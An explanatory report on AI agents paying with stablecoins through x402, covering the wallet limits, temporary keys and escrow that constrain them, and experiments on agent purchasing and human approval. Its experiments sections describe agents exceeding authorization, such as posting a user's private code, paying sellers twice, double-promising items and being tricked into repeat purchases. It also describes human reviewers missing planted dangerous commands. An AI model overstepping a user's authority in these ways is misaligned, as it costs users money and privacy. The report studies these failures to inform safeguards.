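A *stablecoin* is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at the value of an ordinary currency. Two of the largest, USDC and Tether's USDT, track the US dollar. Plasma's *Do Stablecoin Payments Have Chargebacks?* puts the total value of stablecoins at over $300 billion in September 2025. People hold and send stablecoins on a *blockchain*, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Each account has a public address and a secret key. To pay, the holder signs a transfer with the key, and the computers check the signature and the balance before adding the transfer to the record.

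Chargebacks work because the card networks' rules bind the merchant's bank. A stablecoin payer sends the money to the recipient's address, and no bank is obliged to return it. The stablecoin company Eco explains that the transfer is final once the blockchain confirms it. Issuers can often freeze tokens at an address, but that does not refund the payer. According to Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks*, Shopify tells merchants that customers can't dispute orders paid in USDC and that only the merchant can start a refund.

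Because a stablecoin payment cannot be reversed, the over-budget booking is more dangerous than it would be with a card. If the user cancels the room in time and the hotel keeps the 460, the user has to persuade the hotel to return it or sue.

### How an agent pays through x402

x402 is an open protocol that lets a program pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in 1997 and which, as Visa recounts, hardly anyone used. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed x402 and handed it to a foundation that launched under the Linux Foundation in April 2026.

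Sellers mostly use it to charge for data and computing. An agent looking for a room in Lisbon might buy hotel price data at one cent per request:

1. The agent asks a server for the data.
2. The server answers with the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent signs a payment of $0.01 and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. A *facilitator*, a company that handles x402 payments for sellers, checks the payment.
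5. The server prepares the data, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the data and a confirmation of the payment.

The agent's signature covers the amount, the recipient, the blockchain and an expiry time, so the server can't raise the price afterwards. This resembles European dynamic linking, but under dynamic linking a person normally confirms the payment. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) points out that in x402 the agent signs and the facilitator submits the payment with no human review in between.

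The payment settles in about a second, before the agent has seen the data, so the money is already gone if the data is wrong or useless. Coinbase runs a catalog of x402 services but advises buyers not to treat a listing as an endorsement, because a service only needs to have received a payment to be listed. An agent may also pay twice if a payment is slow to confirm and it signs a new one instead of checking the first.

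### How much agents use it

Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth about $52.7 million between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of 26 cents each. The total fell to $25.62 million after Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

An ordinary script leaves the same record on the blockchain as an AI agent, so Hodge could only estimate the agents' share from payment patterns, using two tests. The looser test counted payers whose payments were small and varied in amount, which gave a share of 7.5%, or roughly $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. It gave 0.6%, or roughly $150,000. The true figure could be higher, since an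 agent that repeatedly pays one service a fixed price looks like a script.

Visa and the data company Artemis, using different filters, counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to April 2026. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports a larger count from the analysis company Chainalysis for a single blockchain, Base, but a raw count of transactions doesn't show how many came from agents. So far, x402 has shown that software can make millions of tiny payments, but there is little evidence on how it would work for a purchase as large as a hotel stay.

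### Limits that apply before the payment

The simplest limits run in the agent's own payment software. Coinbase's x402 software for buyers can cap each payment and the total over a period, and can restrict whom the agent pays. It reserves the amount before paying and keeps the reservation if it can't tell whether the payment went through. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign payments with other software that has no caps.

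Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a safer arrangement for companies, in which the agent never holds the key. The agent has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the company's limits before signing. The company depends on Fireblocks to apply them correctly.

**Wallet contracts** remove this dependence. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, whose computers run it the same way for everyone. If a smart contract holds the user's money, it can block any payment that breaks its rules. Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* describes a wallet whose owners give an agent's address an allowance of a particular token, either once or for each period. The agent can spend up to that amount on its own, and larger payments need the wallet's normal signatures.

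Safe's allowance doesn't restrict whom the agent pays. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* offers a similar allowance with fixed start and end dates. According to Base's documentation, the contract transfers the money to the agent's own account, so it can't control where the money goes next. Other wallets do restrict recipients. Zarpay's *Spending Limits*, for example, describes an allowance with a list of permitted destinations. Such a list makes a stolen key nearly useless to a thief who doesn't control a listed address, but it also prevents the agent from paying a hotel that the user didn't know to list.

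**Temporary keys** give an agent narrow powers for a limited time. According to Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile*, such a key on the Tempo blockchain can have an expiry time, a spending limit and a list of recipients. For the Lisbon trip, a user might issue a key that expires at midnight and can spend up to $400. Spark's *Session Key* notes that a thief who steals such a key gets only the powers it carries, not the full access that the account's main key gives.

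A wallet can require **a second signature** from a person. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends, as one option, a wallet with three signers, the agent and two people, any two of whom must sign each payment. The agent prepares and signs a payment, which then waits until one of the people signs it too. Safe warns that collecting signatures can take minutes or hours, which is acceptable for a hotel booking but far too slow for a one-cent data request.

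**Time delays** suit mid-sized payments. Some wallet software can hold a payment for a set time, such as 15 minutes, and let the user cancel it during that time. This restores some of the protection that chargebacks gave the user, provided the wallet sends a notice and the user reads it in time. The seller must also be willing to wait.

**Escrow** holds the money after the agent pays but before the seller receives it. *Scheme: authCapture*, a specification for x402, lets a buyer lock up a maximum amount, which can later go to the seller or back to the buyer. A hotel guest's money could stay in escrow until check-in. Circle, which issues USDC, has a similar tool that adds a dispute period, according to Eco.

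The fairness of escrow depends on who or what controls the release of the money. Under the x402 specification, the seller chooses this, and it can be the facilitator or a smart contract. A hotel could therefore pick a rule that releases the money as soon as the hotel confirms the booking. Even a neutral arbiter would probably let the hotel keep the money for the non-refundable room, because the hotel supplied what the agent ordered.

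| Limit | Who can change it | What a thief with the agent's key can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance in a wallet contract | The wallet's owners, with the usual number of signatures | Take the allowance each period until the owners cancel it |
| Temporary key | The holder of the account's main key or an administrator key | Spend what the key allows until it expires |
| Second signature | The same number of signers as for a payment | Propose payments, but not complete them alone |
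| Time delay | Whoever administers the wallet | Start a payment, which the user can still cancel |
| Escrow | The seller sets the terms, and the buyer accepts them by paying | Pay a fake seller whose escrow releases the money at once |

These answers assume that the thief has only the agent's key. Someone who steals enough of the owners' keys can remove the limits. Users can create the same danger by giving an agent the main key for convenience. Stablecoin Insider warns that a wallet key imported onto the user's own computer bypasses Circle's spending policies, and that anyone who ever gave such a key to an agent should empty the address. Logging an agent out doesn't cancel a permission on the blockchain, so the user has to revoke it there.

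### Ten dollars a day

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can spend 10 USDC a day on cloud services and needs the user's approval for anything more. A traveler could set up a similar policy in a Safe wallet, but without the restriction to cloud services. The agent would get an allowance of 10 USDC a day. It would hold one of the wallet's keys, the traveler would keep two more on separate devices, and larger payments would need signatures from two of the three keys.

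Suppose the agent makes these payments on one day, and USDC is worth exactly a dollar:

| Payment | Allowance left beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests for hotel prices at $0.01 each | $10 | The agent pays $2 alone |
| A $6 city map | $8 | The agent pays alone |
| The over-budget booking, $460 | $2 | The user must sign |
| The non-refundable booking, $380 | $2 | The user must sign |

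Both bookings stop because any hotel room costs more than the allowance. As with ChatGPT Wallet, the user can then spot the problem with the $460 booking but may see nothing wrong with the $380 one, because a blockchain transfer normally contains no cancellation terms. After the second signature, the user cannot recover the money for the non-refundable room.

A higher allowance makes this worse. At $400 a day, the over-budget booking would still need a signature, but the agent could pay for the non-refundable booking without one.

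Even the $10 policy has the same gap that ChatGPT Wallet and AP2 have when a hotel takes payment at the desk. If the hotel asks for only a $10 deposit in advance, an agent that has spent nothing else that day can commit the user to the non-refundable stay without approval.

If a thief steals the agent's key and the user doesn't notice for 30 days, the loss is about $300. The thief can take $10 just before the allowance resets and another $10 just after. MetaMask's agent wallet avoids this by counting everything spent in the previous 24 hours. Removing the allowance also takes two signatures, so the user has to sign with both personal keys to stop the thief. A user who has lost a device holding one of those keys could not do this without the stolen agent key, so it would be wise to keep a spare.

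### What rules on a blockchain can and cannot enforce

Acharya would put all the checks into smart contracts, so that no company has to approve the agent's payments or be trusted to enforce the user's limits. This is an advantage because a bank can change its terms, and an employee can make an exception for a persuasive caller. A smart contract applies a $10 cap to everyone at all times, and anyone can read the rule. Coinbase offers spend permissions, which run on the blockchain, and "policies", which run on its own computers and cover more types of transaction.

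Acharya's claim that a thief who steals the agent's key gains nothing without a permission signed by the user is too optimistic. In Acharya's design, the agent may store the signed permission, so a thief who takes over the agent's computer could get both. Under a standing rule such as 10 USDC a day, the contract doesn't require a new signed permission for each payment. The paper analyzes the design's security by argument and reports no tests.

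The survey by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, divides a payment between agents into four stages: finding a seller, authorizing the payment, making it, and recording it. At the authorization stage, existing systems check whether each transaction is allowed, but this does not show whether a series of transactions still serves the user. An agent can repeat a purchase, split a large one into small ones, or time payments to fit the rules. Agents working together can also divide the spending so that each stays within its own limits.

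Some current policies do limit total spending, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that current policies do not capture it. The survey itself lists policies with cumulative limits, and the allowances from Safe and Coinbase work this way. They limit splitting just as the monthly caps in Britain and India do. However, a contract can't judge the purpose of a payment. An agent might buy the same hotel price list for 50 cents 20 times a day, because a web page has tricked it or because it keeps losing the result. Every payment would be valid and the total would be exactly $10, but the user would get nothing for $9.50 of it.

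The survey finds a similar gap after payment, because a blockchain proves that money moved but not that the seller delivered anything. Zhang and colleagues describe A402, a design in which the payment becomes final only when the seller releases the result of its work. That could protect someone who buys a computation, but not someone who books a hotel room, because no program can check on the blockchain whether the guest received the room.

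Rules on a blockchain are therefore probably the most reliable way to enforce a spending cap or a list of approved recipients, but they can't be used to judge whether a purchase was sensible. A smart contract could check for a right to a refund only if someone supplied the hotel's terms in machine-readable form, as AP2's signed records might. If the rules fail, the user also bears the loss, whereas a European bank that pays beyond an agreed limit probably owes its customer a refund.

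Zhang and colleagues want future systems to track how much an agent spends, how often and with whom, and to tighten its permissions when its behavior changes. Someone has to run that monitor, which brings back the intermediary that Acharya hoped to remove. The user could reduce how much they have to trust the monitor by letting it pause the agent or lower its allowance, but never raise it. A faulty or hijacked monitor could then delay a payment but not send one.

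## Experiments on agents that buy and people who approve

An allowance protects a user only if the agent mostly follows its instructions while spending, and a second signature only if the signer notices what is wrong with the payment. Staged authority relies on both conditions, which researchers have tested since 2025, usually in separate experiments.

### Over the limit and non-refundable

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the two sample bookings. The researchers tested sixteen language models on buying clothes and booking hotel rooms. Each model received a short card with the shopper's history and request, a description of the item, the return or cancellation terms, and a line comparing the price with the shopper's limit. It then chose how far to go, from recommending the item to buying it. The researchers usually changed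 one fact at a time, such as making a returnable item final sale, so they could attribute any change in behavior to it.

When the price was 20% over the limit, such as 480 for a room with a limit of 400, the models went ahead in only 0.4% of cases. Even the models that bought most freely below the limit stopped above it. The over-budget booking therefore looks like a rare mistake, at least when the agent sees the full price next to the limit. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of merchants' websites, describes an agent that has read everything a page shows for the chosen dates and still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. An agent that books from such a page may exceed the limit without misreading anything.

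The models were much less consistent about cancellation terms. Shimizu and colleagues varied the user's standing instruction in five steps, from buying only if certain and otherwise asking to just buying the best match. The models held back from 81% of non-refundable rooms under the most cautious wording and 10% under the loosest.

Nobody in the experiment had asked for a refundable room, so these bookings did not break an instruction. But they suggest that if a user's request for a refundable room reaches the agent without the word "refundable", the agent will usually book the non-refundable room, because nothing else stops it. The sixteen models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more careful.

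Fifteen people also imagined being the shopper in 270 such cases and chose the most they would let the agent do without asking. Even when every fact was favorable, they did not let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments, and in most of those they wanted it to confirm first. People disagreed widely about how much to allow. They agreed most about reversibility and least about price and taste, so a common rule for irreversible purchases would probably suit more people than a common spending limit.

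Shimizu and colleagues found that models made fewer unauthorized purchases when their instructions included a written summary of the person's preferences. With the summary, the models bought in 11% to 48% of the cases in which the person had not authorized an automatic purchase, down from 39% to 87% without it. The researchers derived each summary from the person's answers to the same cases, so rules that a user writes in advance might work less well.

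### Small payments with real money

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested twelve current models with real stablecoin. Each model attempted 80 tasks in which it bought data through x402 for a few cents, within a fixed budget. The sellers were simulated, and some were dishonest. For example, they might charge more than the listed price or ask for a second payment for something the agent had already bought.

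Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. With only 80 tasks, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. Across all twelve models, 175 of 960 runs failed, and 119 of these included a payment or budget error.

The results depended heavily on the model. When a seller asked for a second payment for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times, although Sonnet had passed every task that tested only whether it could work within a budget. A provider that swaps one model for a cheaper one from the same company may therefore change how safely its agent handles money, even if the user's limits stay the same.

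A spending cap would not have caught these repeat payments. In one task with a budget of $0.024, both models had spent $0.012 when a seller asked to be paid again. Opus refused and bought the data elsewhere for $0.010, for a total of $0.022. Sonnet paid the seller another $0.001 and finished at $0.013. Sonnet spent less despite its mistake, so only checking the payment against its earlier receipts would reveal the error.

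Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to test the models. They ran each task once per model, and the amounts of money involved were far below the price of a hotel room.

### Other ways of exceeding an instruction

Agents can also exceed their authority without overspending. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel and online shopping. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and tells the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there. Agents did something the user had not authorized in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, which covered four 2026 models with different software and settings.

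The researchers built the tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, so the rate they found, one task in five, shows how agents behave in situations known to cause trouble. The rate for ordinary errands is probably lower, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one.

Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference to the violation rate, which was 19.3% with little reasoning and 19.1% with more. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations (23.5%) than malicious instructions hidden in the agent's materials (17.6%). Many of these violations would therefore still occur even with defenses against hijacking.

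Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, its settings and the type of task, but asking may not have caused it, because agents might ask mainly when the boundary is easy to see. The agents consulted the user in 32% of runs overall, ranging from 8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 46% for Claude Sonnet 5. If a design lets the model decide when to ask, as OpenAI's Operator did, the user's protection depends heavily on which model it uses.

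*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 trading agents each. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. They made 71 such attempts, and 107 when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines.

Part of this increase came from more trading. Agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, while double promises rose from about 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals. The agents' difficulty keeping track of earlier commitments seems to matter more than the deadline. A buying agent with the same weakness might book two rooms for one trip, each within the limit.

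### Earlier experiments with markets

Some of the best-known experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buying and selling agents haggled over 50 products, using nine models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. For a product that cost 100 in shops and 60 wholesale, the buyer's five possible budgets ranged from 48 to 120. A buyer with a budget of 48 should walk away, because it can't reach a deal with a seller that refuses to sell at a loss. Wang and colleagues report that some agents in the experiment exceeded their buyers' budgets. The newer results from Shimizu and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at respecting a stated price limit, but the agents in that study did not have to bargain.

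Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants' agents. They scored each order as

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of the right order to the customer and P is the price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the right order is worth 40. A suitable meal at 18 then scores 22, while a meal at 15 from a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating scores −15. This is harsher than real life for the non-refundable booking, which costs the user nothing if the trip goes ahead.

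The agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a restaurant gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering something better. Customers' total score also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Neither Shimizu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested for these weaknesses, so it is unclear whether current models share them.

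An agent that books the first acceptable room breaks no instruction. But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) presents a way to detect such habits with a mock online shop, where randomly changing the listings shows what affects the agent's choice.

Anthropic has let its models trade with real money. Its *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first AI shopkeeper lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes well below cost. Tangermann's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* describes a later kiosk at The Wall Street Journal, where the AI started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Both agents ran a business with broad freedom, which is harder than booking a room.

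Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace for employees, went better. In it, 69 employees told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned.

In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated their deals as about equally fair with either model, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Newer models have replaced both, but users still can't see what price a better agent would have got.

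### How often people approve

The best figures on approval come from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands on a developer's computer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some stop reviewing requests altogether. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

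An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless, because most commands are routine. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%, so the approval rate hardly distinguishes the two.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

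Planting errors is a better way to measure reviewers' attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals with serious mistakes and blocking those proposals before they can do harm. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

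The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, because they were equally low at the start.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern when it followed people who review real code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65%. The agents may have earned some of this trust, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that habit was the better explanation.

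### What people miss

Most people find purchases easier to judge than commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were ones nobody had requested, such as buying travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25.

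People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Of these 34 people, 12 approved the insurance and 11 approved the lounge pass. Some may have read the request carefully and decided that they wanted the insurance, so at most roughly a third let these purchases through by inattention. The money was also imaginary, which makes approval easier.

A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask". When the agent asked, 19 of these 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who had to approve each action.

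The second group answered about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 in the first, but approved more of what they should have questioned. It is unclear why, because the two groups also saw different screens and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the second group instead of at random. Still, the result counts against the hope that people will approve more carefully when asked less often.

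Confidence is a poor guide to how well someone has checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find. A traveler could make the same mistake by checking a hotel's photographs, location and price, then feeling sure about a room whose cancellation terms never appeared on the screen.

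Showing people everything an agent did does not ensure that they catch its mistakes. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors when they had a long record of the agent's steps to read.

### Asking about every purchase or only some

A rough calculation shows how these findings apply to staged authority. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year for its user, of which 90 are small and easy to return and 10 are large or irreversible. The agent gets 2% of each group wrong. A small mistake costs 5 in return postage, and a large one costs 380, as with the non-refundable room when the trip falls through.

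Without approval, the user can expect to lose 90 × 0.02 × 5 = 9 on small purchases and 10 × 0.02 × 380 = 76 on large ones, or 85 in total. Approval reduces this by the share of mistakes the user catches. The first two rows below use the rates from Anthropic's test. The third uses a rate close to Yan's, and the fourth assumes that this rate falls by a third when the agent asks about everything.

| Share of mistakes the user catches | Expected loss if the agent asks about all 100 | Expected loss if it asks about the 10 |
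|---|---|---|
| 17% either way | 71 | 72 |
| 5% when asked 100 times, 17% when asked 10 times | 81 | 72 |
| 60% either way | 34 | 39 |
| 40% when asked 100 times, 60% when asked 10 times | 51 | 39 |

If people stay equally attentive however often the agent asks, asking about everything is slightly better, because it also catches some small mistakes. If frequent requests make them less attentive, asking about only the large purchases is better. In general, it is better to ask only about the large ones when

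c₂ / c₁ > 1 + S / H

where c₁ is the share of mistakes the user catches when asked about everything, c₂ is the share when asked only about large purchases, and S and H are the expected losses on small and large purchases without approval. Here S / H is 9/76, so c₂ needs to be only about 12% higher than c₁, for example 17% instead of 15%.

This condition does not depend on the agent's error rate, provided the rate is the same for both kinds of purchase. Doubling the rate doubles every loss in the table but leaves the better choice unchanged. A lower rate would still reduce losses. Without any approvals, cutting it from 2% to 1% would reduce the expected loss from 85 to about 43, a larger reduction than either form of approval achieves when people catch 17% of mistakes.

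The result therefore depends mainly on how much attention declines with repetition. Anthropic's test suggests a steep decline, but it measured dozens of requests in one session, and a hundred purchases spread over a year might tire people much less. Yan's experiment shows no benefit from fewer requests, although it wasn't designed to isolate that effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a simulation in which the safest system asks less often than it could, but the researchers programmed the simulated reviewers to tire. An experiment that varied only the number of purchases people had to approve, over several weeks and with their own money, would help settle the question.

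Mistaken refusals may be a stronger reason than time to ask users for approval less often. People in Yan's study spent only about eight seconds on each action, but those who reviewed every action approved only 94.1% of the ones the task required. At that rate, a user asked about each of 100 good purchases would refuse about six, compared with fewer than one if the agent asked about only ten.

Selective asking also relies on software to recognize which purchases are large or irreversible. With the rates in the table's second row, asking about the ten large purchases saves about 13, while asking about all 100 saves about 4. Selective asking would therefore save more even if the software missed up to two thirds of the bad large purchases.

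But the software may miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. If the agent misreads a non-refundable rate as refundable, and the software relies on that reading to decide whether to ask the user, the agent will book the room at 380 without asking.
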